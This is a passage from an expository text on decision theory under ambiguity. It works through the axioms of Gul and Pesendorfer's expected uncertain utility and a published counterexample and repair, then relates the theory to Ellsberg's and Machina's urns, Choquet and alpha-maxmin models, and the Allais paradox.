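The act (yDx)Ex pays y where D and E both occur, and x everywhere else. Under A3, the decision maker is indifferent to replacing D with any other diffuse event D′. If E is the whole state space, she is therefore indifferent between bets with the same prizes on any two diffuse events.

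That special case implies the rest of the axiom. The event that coincides with D′ inside E and with D outside E is also diffuse, so she is indifferent between a bet on it and a bet on D. The two bets differ only inside E, and E is ideal, so she must remain indifferent when both bets are changed to pay x outside E.

The argument for A3, as before, is that her probabilities do not distinguish one diffuse event from another. But A3 conflicts with the seemingly harmless principle that a bet improves when its winning event expands to include another event that matters to her. Gul and Pesendorfer adopt this principle as an axiom in their 2019 model.

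The conflict appears when three diffuse events, D₁, D₂ and D₃, divide up the state space. Under A3, a bet on D₁ is as good as a bet on "D₁ or D₂". The principle is consistent with this only if D₂ does not matter to her. Then a bet on D₂ would be as good as the losing prize for certain, and a bet on "D₁ or D₃" would be as good as the winning prize for certain. But D₂ and "D₁ or D₃" are both diffuse, so A3 makes these two bets equally good. She would therefore be indifferent between the losing prize and the winning prize, which A2 rules out.

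A person can prefer a bet on one diffuse event to a bet on another without either event being ideal. An event is ideal if it passes the sure-thing test, and being a better bet than some other event does not help it pass. The preference may reflect some information about the events' probabilities, but vague information can rank events without giving either of them a probability. Gul and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an urn of ten numbered balls in ten possible colours, where nobody knows the colour of any ball. They imagine a group of people who all prefer a bet on five of the colours to a bet on three of the numbers, and a bet on seven of the numbers to a bet on five of the colours. These preferences place the probability of the five colours between 0.3 and 0.7 but do not narrow it further.

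People may also care about where the uncertainty comes from. Gul and Pesendorfer's later paper *Hurwicz expected utility and subjective sources* starts from experiments in which subjects strictly prefer one of two prospects that yield the same distribution of money. Someone who follows football but not the weather might prefer an ambiguous bet on a match to one on rainfall, even if both events are diffuse for her. Choquet expected utility can represent this preference because, as Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged in 2008, it can give different diffuse events different weights.

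Without A3, the value of "either $10 or $60" would depend on the event that decides between them, so the theory would lose its interval utility. The axiom suits a person whose prior contains everything she knows, but few people are in that position. Anyone with a hunch about a diffuse event has a reason to reject A3.

### A preference that satisfies all six axioms but not the theory

Gul and Pesendorfer's 2014 theorem states that A1 to A6 characterise expected uncertain utility. Ten years later, Grant and colleagues published a counterexample.

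Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and let μ be the uniform measure. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the lower and upper bounds in the envelope of f, suppose that a person values acts by

V(f) = ∫ (½ f₁ + ½ f₂) dμ over the first half of the interval + ∫ (⅔ f₁ + ⅓ f₂) dμ over the second half.

She weights the two bounds equally when the number is below 1/2, but weights the lower bound twice as heavily as the upper one when the number is above 1/2. Her ideal events are exactly the μ-measurable events. She satisfies A1 because V assigns every act a number, and A2 because a larger payoff in every state raises both bounds. A3 holds because the envelope of (yDx)Ex does not depend on D. The two bounds of an ideal act coincide, so V is its expected payoff, and A4 and A5 follow. A6 holds because the averages converge when the acts do.

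Now take a diffuse event D and two bets:

- f pays m if D occurs and the number is below 1/2, and l otherwise;
- g pays m if D occurs and the number is above 1/2, and l otherwise.

In expected uncertain utility, each bet has probability 1/2 of giving the interval [l, m] and probability 1/2 of giving l for certain. Both are therefore worth ½u(l, m) + ½u(l, l), and she should be indifferent. But the formula above gives

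V(f) = l + (m − l)/4 and V(g) = l + (m − l)/6.

If prizes run from $0 to $120, f is worth $30 and g is worth $20. Using a different prior cannot reconcile this preference with the theory, because she ranks ideal acts by their expected payoff under μ, so any prior that represents her choices must be μ.

The six axioms allow this because A3 replaces D with D′ while holding E fixed. None of the axioms compares a diffuse bet in one half of the interval with the same bet in the other half. This person's attitude to ambiguity depends on the state, which can be reasonable. If the second half of the interval represents losing her job, for example, she might well be warier of unknown odds there.

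### A gap in the proof

Grant and colleagues also found that the 2014 proof does not establish that the ideal events form a sigma-algebra. An event is ideal only if the sure-thing condition holds for all acts f, g, h and h′. For countable unions, the proof shows this only for ideal acts, because part (i) of A6 applies only to them. Using envelopes to approximate the other acts would make the argument circular, because the construction of envelopes assumes that the ideal events form a sigma-algebra.

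Without one, for example, only finite unions of intervals might be ideal. Let A consist of infinitely many intervals: 1/2 to 1, 1/8 to 1/4, 1/32 to 1/16, and so on. The ideal events inside A would include events with probabilities 1/2, 5/8, 21/32 and so on, approaching 2/3. No ideal event inside A would be the largest, so A would have no core, and a bet on A would have no envelope.

This problem is less damaging than the counterexample. Grant and colleagues show that the proof is incomplete at this point, but they do not construct a preference that satisfies A1 to A6 and whose ideal events fail to form a sigma-algebra. The ideal events in the counterexample do form one. Their result therefore leaves open whether the original axioms guarantee a sigma-algebra. The problem also affects the probabilities of ideal events less than it affects the envelopes. According to Abdellaoui and Wakker, it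 was long an open question whether Savage's analysis works when events form only an algebra, which need not contain countable unions. Kopylov proved in 2007 that it does.

### The corrected axioms

The repair leaves A1, A2, A4 and A5 as they were. Grant and colleagues strengthen A3 to

A3\*: yDx ≽ z implies (yD′x)Ex ≽ zEx.

In words, if a diffuse bet is at least as good as a sure payment z, it must still be at least as good when she gets the bet or the payment only on an ideal event E, and x otherwise. The diffuse event may change at the same time. Grant and colleagues prove that, given A1, this is equivalent to A3 together with another condition:

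A7: xDy ≽ z implies (xDy)Ef ≽ zEf for every act f.

A7 does for diffuse bets what Savage's P3 does for prizes. If a diffuse bet is exactly as good as $50 for certain, it must also be exactly as good as $50 on any ideal event. A7 rules out the bet being worse than $50 on an ideal event, and this also rules out its being better. If the bet were strictly better than $50 on E and no worse on the complement of E, it would be strictly better than $50 overall.

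The person in the counterexample violates A7. With prizes from $0 to $120, she values a diffuse bet over the whole interval at $50, because its average value is $60 on the first half and $40 on the second. She therefore prefers it to $48 for certain. If she receives the bet or the $48 only when the number is above 1/2, and nothing otherwise, the bet is worth $20 to her and the payment $24, so she prefers the payment.

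The 2008 working paper by Gul and Pesendorfer already contained an axiom that excludes this person. Its Axiom 4 required that if f ≻ g, then fEh ≻ gEh for every ideal event E that matters, whenever f and g are each either constant or made up entirely of diffuse events. Gul and Pesendorfer justified it by arguing that a diffuse bet looks the same on every ideal event, much as a constant act does. Their reasoning applies to any prizes l and m. In the counterexample, the diffuse bet is worth l + (5/12)(m − l) overall, so it beats a sure payment of l + 0.4(m − l). On the second half, its average value is only l + (1/3)(m − l), so it loses to the same payment there, which violates the axiom.

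A4 in the 2014 paper is a different axiom, which corresponds to part of Axiom 3 in the working paper. The counterexample therefore works against the published axioms but not the earlier ones, and A7 restores much of what the old Axiom 4 required. But the working paper has the same gap concerning countable unions, because its proof also checks only ideal acts.

To close that gap, Grant and colleagues replace part (i) of A6 with a condition based on Kenneth Arrow's axiom of monotone continuity:

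Axiom A6\*(i) requires that if E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ … are ideal events with intersection E∞, and g ≽ fEₙf′ ≽ h for every n, then g ≽ fE∞f′ ≽ h.

The events must be ideal, but the acts can be arbitrary. Part (ii) is unchanged. By the corrected theorem, a preference satisfies A1, A2, A3\*, A4, A5 and A6\* if and only if it has an expected uncertain utility representation.

### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the ideal events form a sigma-algebra. For the intersection of two ideal events E and E′, suppose that f is at least as good as g when both acts pay h outside E ∩ E′. The acts differ only inside E′, so changing what they pay outside E′ from h to h′ does not affect the ranking. They also differ only inside E, so the same change outside E does not affect it either. So f is still at least as good as g when both acts pay h′ outside E ∩ E′.

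A countable intersection needs the new continuity axiom. Let E₁, E₂, … be shrinking ideal events with intersection E∞, and suppose that the sure-thing condition fails, so that

fE∞h ≽ gE∞h but gE∞h′ ≻ fE∞h′.

1. By continuity, gEₙh′ ≻ fEₙh′ for large enough n. Since Eₙ is ideal, h can replace h′, which gives gEₙh ≻ fEₙh.
2. In the limit, gE∞h ≽ fE∞h. Together with the first half of the supposition, this means that she is indifferent between fE∞h and gE∞h.
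3. These two acts agree outside Eₙ, so she remains indifferent if both pay h′ there. They still pay h in the region between E∞ and Eₙ, but that region shrinks to nothing as n grows.
4. In the limit she is indifferent between fE∞h′ and gE∞h′, which contradicts the second half of the supposition.

An ideal event must also pass the test when the acts differ outside it. For this, Grant and colleagues use a theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968. Gorman studied when a person's ranking of some goods doesn't depend on how much she has of others, and what follows when two groups of goods with this property overlap. Grant and colleagues apply his result by treating an act's outcomes on E∞, on the rest of E₁, and outside E₁ as three goods. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility* defines unambiguous events by a weaker test and instead assumes as an axiom that they are closed under intersection.

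Given a sigma-algebra, every event has a core. It follows that every act has an envelope and that any two envelopes of the same act differ only on an event of probability zero.

The last step is to construct the interval utility u. Savage's theorem, applied to ideal acts, gives the prior μ and a utility v for sure payments. For any prizes x ≤ y, u(x, y) is defined as v(z), where z is the sure payment that is exactly as good as a diffuse bet between x and y. A2 and continuity ensure that z exists and lies between x and y. A3 ensures that the choice of diffuse event does not matter, and A7 ensures that the same z is as good as the bet on every ideal event.

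Any act with finitely many outcomes can now be reduced to an ideal act, one part of its ideal split at a time. In the earlier ticket example, a diffuse bet between $10 and $60 over the whole state space was exactly as good as $25 for certain. A7 also allows $25 to replace the uncertain prize on tickets 21 to 70 alone. After a similar replacement on tickets 71 to 100, only sure payments remain, and expected utility gives their value. For an act with infinitely many outcomes, the proof rounds the payoffs up and down to finer and finer steps and applies part (ii) of A6\*.

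Conversely, every preference with an expected uncertain utility representation satisfies the new axioms. If u(x, y) = v(z), then on any ideal event E the bet and the payment both contribute μ(E)·v(z), and A7 follows. For continuity, changing an act only between E∞ and Eₙ changes its value by at most v(m) − v(l) times the probability of that region, and this probability goes to zero as n grows. A clear experimental violation of A3\* would therefore count against the theory itself, whatever prior or interval utility one chose.

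### What the choices identify

The prior is unique. The interval utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any ranking. Gul and Pesendorfer stated this in 2008 and noted that the argument is standard. Choices among ideal acts determine μ and v, as in Savage's theory, and each diffuse bet then determines one value of u. Setting u(l, l) = 0 and u(m, m) = 1 makes u unique.

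The probabilities are unique only if the utility function is the same in every state. Suppose money is worth twice as much to someone when it rains. An observer could instead double the odds of rain, use one utility function for all weather, and predict the same choices among ideal acts. The theorem gives the second description, but the choices alone do not show that its probabilities are what she believes. Savage's theorem has the same limitation.

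The theorem also assumes a rich supply of ideal events (A5). The person in the drug example violates this axiom because she cannot divide "success" into smaller ideal events. Gul and Pesendorfer defend the assumption by noting that Savage's theory and any model that uses Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel also include it.

Abdellaoui and Wakker derive Savage's result with two weaker conditions in place of P6. One excludes an infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely events that matter to the agent. The other, solvability, requires that if improving an act's prize on an event B turns the act from worse than another act g to better than g, then making the same improvement on some part of B makes it exactly as good as g. With two prizes, these conditions allow a finite state space of n equally likely states. Expected uncertain utility excludes this case by definition, because every ideal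 event of positive probability must be divisible under its prior.

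## How does the theory represent aversion to uncertainty?

The theory separates what a person perceives, which her prior describes, from her attitudes, which her interval utility describes. The prior specifies which events she can give a probability and what those probabilities are. The values u(x, x) describe her attitude to risk, because they determine how she ranks acts that depend only on ideal events. The values u(x, y), with x below y, describe her attitude to outcomes that she cannot narrow down any further. Gul and Pesendorfer wanted this division for use in applied economics, where models usually give everyone the same probabilities, apart from differences in information, and let tastes vary from person to person.

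An observer can measure attitude to uncertainty separately from attitude to risk by matching a diffuse bet with a bet on an ideal event. Suppose two people find a diffuse bet on $100 as good as winning $100 with a known probability of 0.3. The first has v(x) = x and would accept $30 for certain in place of either bet. The second has v(x) = √x and would accept $9. Her lower price comes entirely from risk aversion, since she would also accept $9 for the known 30 percent chance. In the rule for bets with two prizes, both people have t = 0.3.

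### A definition in dollars

In their 2008 working paper, Gul and Pesendorfer call a person *uncertainty averse* if, for any intervals [x, y] and [a, b] and any amount k > 0,

u(x + k, y) − u(x, y) ≥ u(a, b + k) − u(a, b).

When the two intervals are equally likely, she would rather add k to the bottom of one than to the top of the other. It follows that she likes a fair coin toss between x and y at least as much as a diffuse bet between them:

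u(x, y) ≤ ½v(x) + ½v(y).

She also likes a sure payment of (x + y)/2 at least as much as the diffuse bet. With two fixed prizes, the inequality for the coin toss becomes t ≤ ½.

Gul and Pesendorfer redefined uncertainty aversion in *Expected Uncertain Utility Theory* (2014). They later noted that the 2014 measure of attitude can compare people who perceive different uncertainty, and that a single parameter captures a person's attitude to bets. When the two prizes are fixed, t is such a parameter. The 2008 definition instead classifies people as averse or not, using dollar changes across every pair of intervals.

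Using dollars makes the 2008 definition depend on attitudes to risk. A person with u(x, y) = 0.9√x + 0.1√y has t = 0.1 for every pair of prizes, so she always strongly prefers a fair coin toss to a diffuse bet. But adding $1 to the top of the interval [0, 0] raises her utility by 0.1, while adding $1 to the bottom of [99, 100] raises it by only 0.045. She fails the definition because a dollar matters more to her when she has nothing. Comparing t with ½ avoids this problem.

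### Uncertain spreads

Economists often describe risk aversion as a dislike of mean-preserving spreads, which make a lottery riskier without changing its average. Gul and Pesendorfer define a similar ordering for acts. The mean of an act is the average midpoint of the intervals in its envelope. An act g is a *mean-preserving uncertain spread* of f if the two have the same mean and f puts more weight on narrow intervals. The second condition means that, for any closed set T of intervals that includes every smaller interval inside each of its members, f's interval is at least as likely as g's to belong to T.

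In the earlier ticket example, the act had the interval [30, 30] with probability 0.2, [10, 60] with probability 0.5 and [0, 90] with probability 0.3. If we lower the bottom of the second interval by $6, to $4, and raise the top of the third by $10, to $100, the average lower bound falls by $3 and the average upper bound rises by $3. The mean of the two averages stays at $37. With u(x, y) = 0.7x + 0.3y, the first change lowers the act's value by 2.1 and the second raises it by 0.9, so the value falls from 26.6 to 25.4.

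Gul and Pesendorfer prove that every uncertainty-averse person likes f at least as much as any uncertain spread of f. They also prove the converse, that if acts f and g have the same mean and every uncertainty-averse person likes f at least as much as g, then g is an uncertain spread of f.

There is a short way to see why. Uncertainty aversion means that a dollar at the bottom of any interval is worth at least as much as a dollar at the top of any other. Some constant c therefore lies between the two rates, and

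u(x, y) = c(x + y) + φ(x, y),

where φ never rises when an interval widens. The first term depends only on an act's mean, so two acts with the same mean can differ only in φ. An uncertain spread moves weight to wider intervals, which cannot raise the average of φ. If g is not an uncertain spread of f, then g gives more weight than f to some set T. A function φ that is close to 1 on T and close to 0 elsewhere then describes an uncertainty-averse person who prefers g.

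The 2008 paper includes a family of examples that the ordering ranks completely. Prizes lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that an act's interval lies inside [x, y] is (y − x)ⁿ. When n is a whole number, this is like drawing n numbers at random and learning only that the prize lies between the lowest and the highest. With one draw, the prize has a known uniform distribution. Each extra draw can only widen the interval, and the mean stays at ½. For the person with u(x, y) = 0.7x + 0.3y, the value is 0.5 with one draw, 0.433 with two and 0.4 with three.

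### Ellsberg's bets

Let t = u(0, 100) again, with utilities of 0 and 1 for the sure prizes. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a person prefers red to black when 1/3 > 2t/3, and black or yellow to red or yellow when 2/3 > 1/3 + 2t/3. Both inequalities hold exactly when t < ½, so with these prizes she makes either both of the usual choices or neither. At t = ½ she is indifferent within each pair, and above ½ she makes the opposite choice in both.

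The same pattern holds for any event. If α(A) is the probability that she cannot assign to A or to its complement, then

V(A) + V(Aᶜ) = 1 − (1 − 2t) · α(A).

For an expected utility maximiser, the two bets are together worth 1. In expected uncertain utility theory, their total value falls short of 1 by α(A)(1 − 2t), where α(A) represents the perception of uncertainty and 1 − 2t represents the attitude towards it.

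### Averse compared with whom?

A value of t below ½ does not make a person wary of every ambiguous bet. Suppose the 60 balls that are not red come in ten colours, and she cannot assign a probability to any division of the balls among those colours. If t = 0.3, she values a bet on one of these colours at 2t/3 = 0.2, so she prefers it to a known 10 percent chance of the same prize, even though dividing the 2/3 evenly would give each colour a probability of only 1/15.

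Other definitions of ambiguity aversion are stricter. Ghirardato and Marinacci's requires that there be an expected utility maximiser with the same tastes for prizes who is never more cautious than she is. No such person exists if t is positive. Suppose the state space is divided into n diffuse events, with n larger than 1/t. An expected utility maximiser's probabilities for these events add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/n. That person values a bet on that event at no more than 1/n, which is less than her value of t.

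Epstein (1999) starts from a fixed collection of unambiguous events and uses it to define uncertainty aversion. As Machina and Siniscalchi explain, his benchmark can be any probabilistically sophisticated person, not only an expected utility maximiser. If the ideal events are the unambiguous ones, this definition also excludes every positive t, by nearly the same argument.

Schmeidler's definition for the Choquet model requires a *convex* capacity, one for which ν(E ∪ F) + ν(E ∩ F) is never less than ν(E) + ν(F). A positive t violates this as well, because two disjoint diffuse events can have a diffuse union. Each of the three is then worth t, and t is less than 2t. Epstein doubted that convexity captures aversion even in Ellsberg's urn, and gave two capacities to show why:

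| Capacity | Red | Black | Yellow | Black or yellow | Red or yellow | Red or black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choices, not convex | 8/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 13/24 | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Opposite choices, convex | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Gul and Pesendorfer's 2009 slides give a stricter definition. A person is *strongly uncertainty averse* if she dislikes mean-preserving spreads in every collection of acts that she judges by the distribution of their outcomes. This holds exactly when u(x, y) = v(x) for some concave v, so that utility depends only on the bottom of the interval. If utility depends even slightly on the top, there are settings uncertain enough that she prefers some gamble to its expected value. The ten colours example shows the same tendency.

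These definitions conflict because they use different comparisons. The 2008 definition compares a diffuse bet with a fair coin, which is natural when an unknown quantity has two possible values but much less natural when it has ten.

### Machina's urn

In 2007 Mark Machina described a variation on Ellsberg's urn that causes trouble for Choquet expected utility. An urn holds 20 balls. Ten are marked 1 or 2, and the other ten are marked 3 or 4, in unknown proportions within each ten. A person is indifferent among bets on any single mark, and she prefers bets on events with a known number of balls, such as "1 or 2", to bets on events such as "1 or 3". She then chooses between two acts:

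| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $0 | $100 | $200 | $50 |
| g | $0 | $200 | $100 | $50 |

Under Choquet expected utility, she must be indifferent between f and g. The Choquet integral ranks the prizes from best to worst and adds their events one at a time. For f, the events are "3", then "2 or 3", then "2, 3 or 4". For g, they are "2", then "2 or 3", then "2, 3 or 4". Only the first event differs, and she is indifferent between betting on 2 and betting on 3, so the capacity gives both events the same weight. Every prize therefore gets the same weight in f as in g.

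Machina thought a flexible model should not force this indifference. Each act is a fifty-fifty gamble between two unresolved pairs of prizes. Act f pairs $0 with $100 and $50 with $200, while g pairs $0 with $200 and $50 with $100. Someone could reasonably care which prizes go together.

In expected uncertain utility, the acts are worth

V(f) = ½u(0, 100) + ½u(50, 200) and V(g) = ½u(0, 200) + ½u(50, 100).

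If u(x, y) = v₁(x) + v₂(y), both expressions contain the same four terms, so the person is again indifferent. Gul and Pesendorfer call this additive property of u *constant absolute uncertainty aversion* because the gain from raising the bottom of an interval does not depend on where the top is. They report that a person who follows their theory is indifferent in every choice of this kind if and only if her u has this property.

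The table gives the utility of each act to three people, all of whom prefer known numbers of balls in the way Machina described.

| u(x, y) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| x + √y | 37.07 | 37.07 |
| √(xy) | 50 | 35.36 |
| √(0.8x + 0.2y) | 6.71 | 7.04 |

The second person gets nothing from a high top prize if the bottom prize is $0, so she would rather pair the $200 with the $50. The third person values the two halves of f the same as $20 and $80 for certain, and the two halves of g the same as $40 and $60. Both pairs average $50, but she is risk averse, so she prefers g. The theory allows either preference, so experiments are needed to find out which one people have.

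This flexibility is limited because the theory still gives no weight to middle prizes. If each half of the urn had three marks, paying $0, $200 and some prize in between, the middle prize would not count in either half. Someone who objects to the indifference that Choquet's theory implies for Machina's urn may also object to this indifference to the middle prize.

### Relations to other models

Gul and Pesendorfer show that expected uncertain utility is a case of Choquet expected utility exactly when a single number t satisfies

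u(x, y) = (1 − t)v(x) + t·v(y) for all x and y.

A Choquet capacity gives a diffuse event the same weight whatever the prizes are. So if a bet on a diffuse event is as good as a bet on an ideal event of probability t for one pair of prizes, the same must be true for every pair. Conversely, if t is the same for every pair, the capacity (1 − t) × inner measure + t × outer measure represents the same choices. The person with u(x, y) = x + √y is outside the Choquet model, because her t is about 0.09 for prizes of $0 and $100 and about 0.07 for $0 and $200. She is still indifferent in Machina's urn, so being outside the Choquet model is not enough to avoid that indifference.

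The Choquet model has a freedom of its own, since it can give different diffuse events different weights.

When u has the form above, the theory is also a case of alpha-maxmin, with α = 1 − t. The set C then contains every finitely additive probability measure that agrees with the prior on ideal events. Gul and Pesendorfer later developed a special case of alpha-maxmin in Savage's setting under the name Hurwicz expected utility. Alpha-maxmin in general allows narrower sets. For example, a person might consider only urns in which black has a probability between 2/9 and 4/9. In expected uncertain utility, C can shrink only if more events become ideal.

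At t = 0, the theory overlaps with Zhang's Choquet model, whose capacity is an inner probability. Gul and Pesendorfer note that this capacity fits their 2008 framework exactly when the known events inside any given event include one with the highest probability. Lehrer's method of integrating with a *partially specified probability* applies to Anscombe and Aumann's two-stage acts, not to Savage's acts.

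### Can people with different attitudes share one perception?

In *Calibrated Uncertainty*, Gul and Pesendorfer start from a group of people instead of one. Their example is a committee that admits PhD students. Half of the past students who resembled candidate *a* succeeded, so every member puts *a*'s probability of success at 0.5. The committee has never admitted anyone like candidate *b*. Members who dislike ambiguity would rather bet on *a*, and members who like it would rather bet on *b*. But all of them would rather bet on candidate *c*, whose known probability of success is 0.6, than on *b*, and on *b* than on candidate *d*, whose known probability is 0.4. If no narrower range of known probabilities bounds *b* in this way for every member, the committee's shared perception is that *b*'s probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

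A shared perception consists of the comparisons on which people agree whatever their attitude to ambiguity, and the comparisons on which they disagree reveal their attitudes. In Ellsberg's urn, people who dislike ambiguity prefer to bet on red and people who like it prefer to bet on black, so the shared perception does not rank the two bets.

Two assumptions connect agreement to ranges. The first is that if everyone would rather bet on A than on B, then everyone would rather bet on Bᶜ than on Aᶜ. An individual who makes Ellsberg's choices doesn't follow this pattern, because they prefer red to black and also prefer the complement of red to the complement of black. Those choices don't contradict the assumption, which applies only where all attitudes agree. The second assumption is that everyone is indifferent between two events with the same range. This follows automatically for people who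 look only at the lower bound or only at the upper bound, but it restricts the preferences of anyone else.

People who agree on how two events rank as bets can disagree once the same event is added to both. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn of numbered balls of unknown colours, and everyone finds "ball 1, and it is red" as good a bet as "ball 2, and it is red". Now add "ball 1, and it is not red" to each. The first becomes "ball 1", which has a known probability, while the second remains ambiguous, so people with different attitudes to ambiguity will rank them differently. Like Gul and Pesendorfer, Nehring (2009) begins with an incomplete ranking of events, but he requires the ranking to stay the same after such additions. He wants a standard of coherent belief, while Gul and Pesendorfer want to describe how people bet.

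The theory describes an individual with a function ρ(a, b), which gives the known probability she finds as good as a range of probabilities from a to b. If ρ is close to a, the lower end of the range, she is averse to ambiguity. She is more averse than another person if she is always at least as willing to accept a narrower range in place of a wider one that contains it. When ρ is smooth and strictly increasing, this means that the ratio of its slope in a to its slope in b is at least as high for her as for the other person at every range. For ρ(a, b) = (1 − t)a + tb, the ratio is (1 − t)/t, which equals 3 when t = ¼.

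Comparing ranges only with known probabilities gives a weaker notion of uncertainty aversion, which can disagree with the stronger one. Gul and Pesendorfer compare ρ(a, b) = min{(a + b)/2, a + b/4} with ρ̂(a, b) = (3a + b)/4. The second function never gives a higher value than the first, so someone with the second is at least as cautious by the weaker notion. But someone with the first is indifferent between the range from 1/8 to 1/2 and the range from 0 to 1, while someone with the second prefers the wider range.

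The claim that two people share a perception is testable. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if a person's ranking of bets fits their model, that ranking determines both her ranges and her function ρ. An observer can therefore compare two people's ranges to see whether they differ. Gul and Pesendorfer expect such differences among voters judging a tax change, because experts may see known odds where others see ambiguity.

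If people also maximise expected utility on unambiguous acts, and satisfy some further conditions, the model becomes alpha-maxmin again, with C now containing only the measures that give every event at least its lower bound. This set is smaller than before, so the number of unknown colours in a bet can matter. But the model no longer allows the preferences that Machina had in mind. Even in its most general version, a person evaluates an act using only the ranges of events of the form "the act pays more than x". If each mark has the same range, these ranges are the same for f and g, so she must be indifferent between them.

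### Where perception and attitude mix

Bets on Ellsberg's urn alone cannot separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how much she dislikes it. Suppose one person knows nothing about the black and yellow balls and has t = 1/3, so she values the bet on black at 2/9. Another person has seen ten black balls and ten yellow balls go into the urn and has t = 1/4. For her, black has inner measure 1/9 and outer measure 5/9, so the bet is worth 1/9 + 1/4 × 4/9, which is also 2/9. The two also agree on the other three bets, even though the second person perceives less ambiguity and dislikes it more.

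A bet on a diffuse event distinguishes the two people, since it is worth 1/3 to the first and 1/4 to the second. Once t is known, an observer can infer from bets on the urn what each person knows about it. But this inference depends on the axiom that all diffuse events are interchangeable. If someone is warier of unknown odds in an urn than in a football match, an observer who measures t with the match will misjudge what that person knows about the urn.

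Whether t describes a taste is also a matter of interpretation. When expected uncertain utility theory coincides with Choquet expected utility, both give the same choices, but t is part of the utility function in the first and part of the capacity in the second. A person who values a diffuse bet at 0.3 might dislike not knowing the odds, or she might believe that unknown odds tend to turn out badly for her. If the members of the committee have the same records and understand them in the same way, differences in how they bet are more plausibly differences in taste. Their bets can contradict the assumption that they share this information, but cannot prove it.

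Attitudes to risk can also affect what the theory counts as perception. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2025) point out that in the 2014 theory a person can measure only her ideal events. If she squares probabilities when she bets, heads in a fair coin toss is not ideal, so the theory cannot describe her, although she knows the odds. A set of measures misdescribes her, because her choices have a maxmin form in which the probability of heads ranges from ¼ to ¾.

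Gul and Pesendorfer make this criticism of sets of measures in *Calibrated Uncertainty*, and their definition of an unambiguous event avoids the problem. An event E is unambiguous if adding it to each of two bets that do not overlap it never changes how she ranks them. Squaring probabilities does not change their order, so heads is unambiguous and keeps its probability of ½. The squaring then counts as part of her attitude to risk.

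## Can the theory allow for Allais choices and several sources of uncertainty?

In expected uncertain utility theory, only ideal events have probabilities, and ideal events must satisfy the sure-thing principle. A person who follows the theory therefore maximises expected utility whenever her prior assigns probabilities to the relevant events. Many people don't maximise expected utility even when an experimenter has told them all the probabilities.

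### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known example at a conference in Paris in 1952. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Most people choose A and D. Let $0 have utility 0, $5 million utility 1 and $1 million utility s. For an expected utility maximiser, preferring A to B means that s > 0.10 + 0.89s, and so 0.11s > 0.10. Preferring D to C means that 0.10 > 0.11s, so she cannot have both preferences.

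If 100 numbered tickets decide the prizes, as in the earlier version, the two choices differ only in the common prize on tickets 12 to 100. The event "12 to 100" is therefore not ideal for someone who picks A and D, even though it has a known probability of 0.89.

Theorists have tried two responses. One is to relax the test so that "12 to 100" keeps its probability. The other is to keep the test and accept that lottery tickets need not be among a person's ideal events.

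### Decomposable events

In *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility*, Grant, Roorda and Yang relax the test. They call an event R *decomposable* if, for all acts f and g,

fRg ≻ g and gRf ≻ g together imply f ≻ g.

Suppose a person who holds g would like to switch to f on R while keeping g elsewhere, and would also like to switch to f outside R while keeping g on R. If R is decomposable, she must then want to switch to f everywhere. This is close to Savage's informal argument for the sure-thing principle, that someone who would prefer f if she learned that R happened, and also if she learned that it didn't, should prefer f now.

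The ideal-event test requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when their common part changes. The new test never changes the common part, so Allais's choices do not violate it. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so switching between them on those tickets changes no payoffs. Every ideal event is decomposable if preferences are complete and transitive, but a decomposable event need not be ideal.

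When known probabilities come from decomposable events, a person's ranking of lotteries must satisfy *betweenness*. If she prefers one lottery to another, she ranks any probability mixture of the two between them, and if she is indifferent between them, she finds the mixture equally good. Expected utility also requires that her ranking of two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion.

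Betweenness still excludes some people who know all the probabilities. Take the person who squares probabilities, and offer her an even chance of a prize with utility 1, which she values at 0.25. She prefers it to a sure payment with utility 0.2. If a separate coin toss decides which of the two she gets, she values the result at

0.2 × (3/4)² + 0.8 × (1/4)² = 0.1625,

which is less than either. Starting from the sure payment, she would refuse to switch to the bet on heads alone or on tails alone, yet she would switch on both. Under the theory's axioms, a decomposable event must also pass the test with every preference reversed, so heads is not decomposable for her.

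### Balancing an act against a reference bet

Envelopes again require a sigma-algebra, which the weaker test does not guarantee. The theory therefore adds an axiom that the intersection of two decomposable events is decomposable. Grant, Roorda and Yang acknowledge that this loses some generality. In the four-colour urn, for example, "red or blue" and "red or green" cannot both be decomposable unless red is too.

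The envelope now records the whole set of possible outcomes, not just the lowest and highest. In the earlier ticket act, for example, tickets 71 to 100 have the set {0, 40, 90} instead of the interval [0, 90].

The value V(f) of an act is the probability p at which she is indifferent between f and a reference bet, which pays the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. A function U(Y, p) measures how far the outcome set Y lies above or below that bet. The value is the unique solution of

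∑ μ(Y) · U(Y, V(f)) = 0,

where μ(Y) is the probability that the envelope gives to Y. It works like a pair of scales, with the sets that beat the reference bet on one side and the sets that fall short of it on the other. Since U depends on p, the same prize can count differently in a good act and in a poor one.

One example in the paper builds on a 1991 model of disappointment by Gul. Let u(Y) be the interval utility of the set's worst and best prizes, and let r = (2 − p) · u(Y) − p. Then U(Y, p) equals r if r is zero or negative, and r/2 if it is positive, so shortfalls count twice as much as gains. (A parameter β, here set to 1, controls the extra weight, and β = 0 gives back the 2014 theory.)

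Suppose $1 million has utility 0.87.

- **A or B.** Setting r to zero gives A a value of 1.74/1.87, or about 0.9305. At p = 0.9305, the 10 percent chance of $5 million adds 0.0070 to the scales for B and the 1 percent chance of nothing takes away 0.0093. The balance is negative, so B is worth less than A.
- **C or D.** D is itself a reference bet, worth 0.10. At p = 0.10, the 11 percent chance of $1 million adds 0.0854 to the scales for C, while the 89 percent chance of nothing takes away 0.0890. C is worth less than D.

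She makes Allais's choices, and with a suitable interval utility she makes Ellsberg's too.

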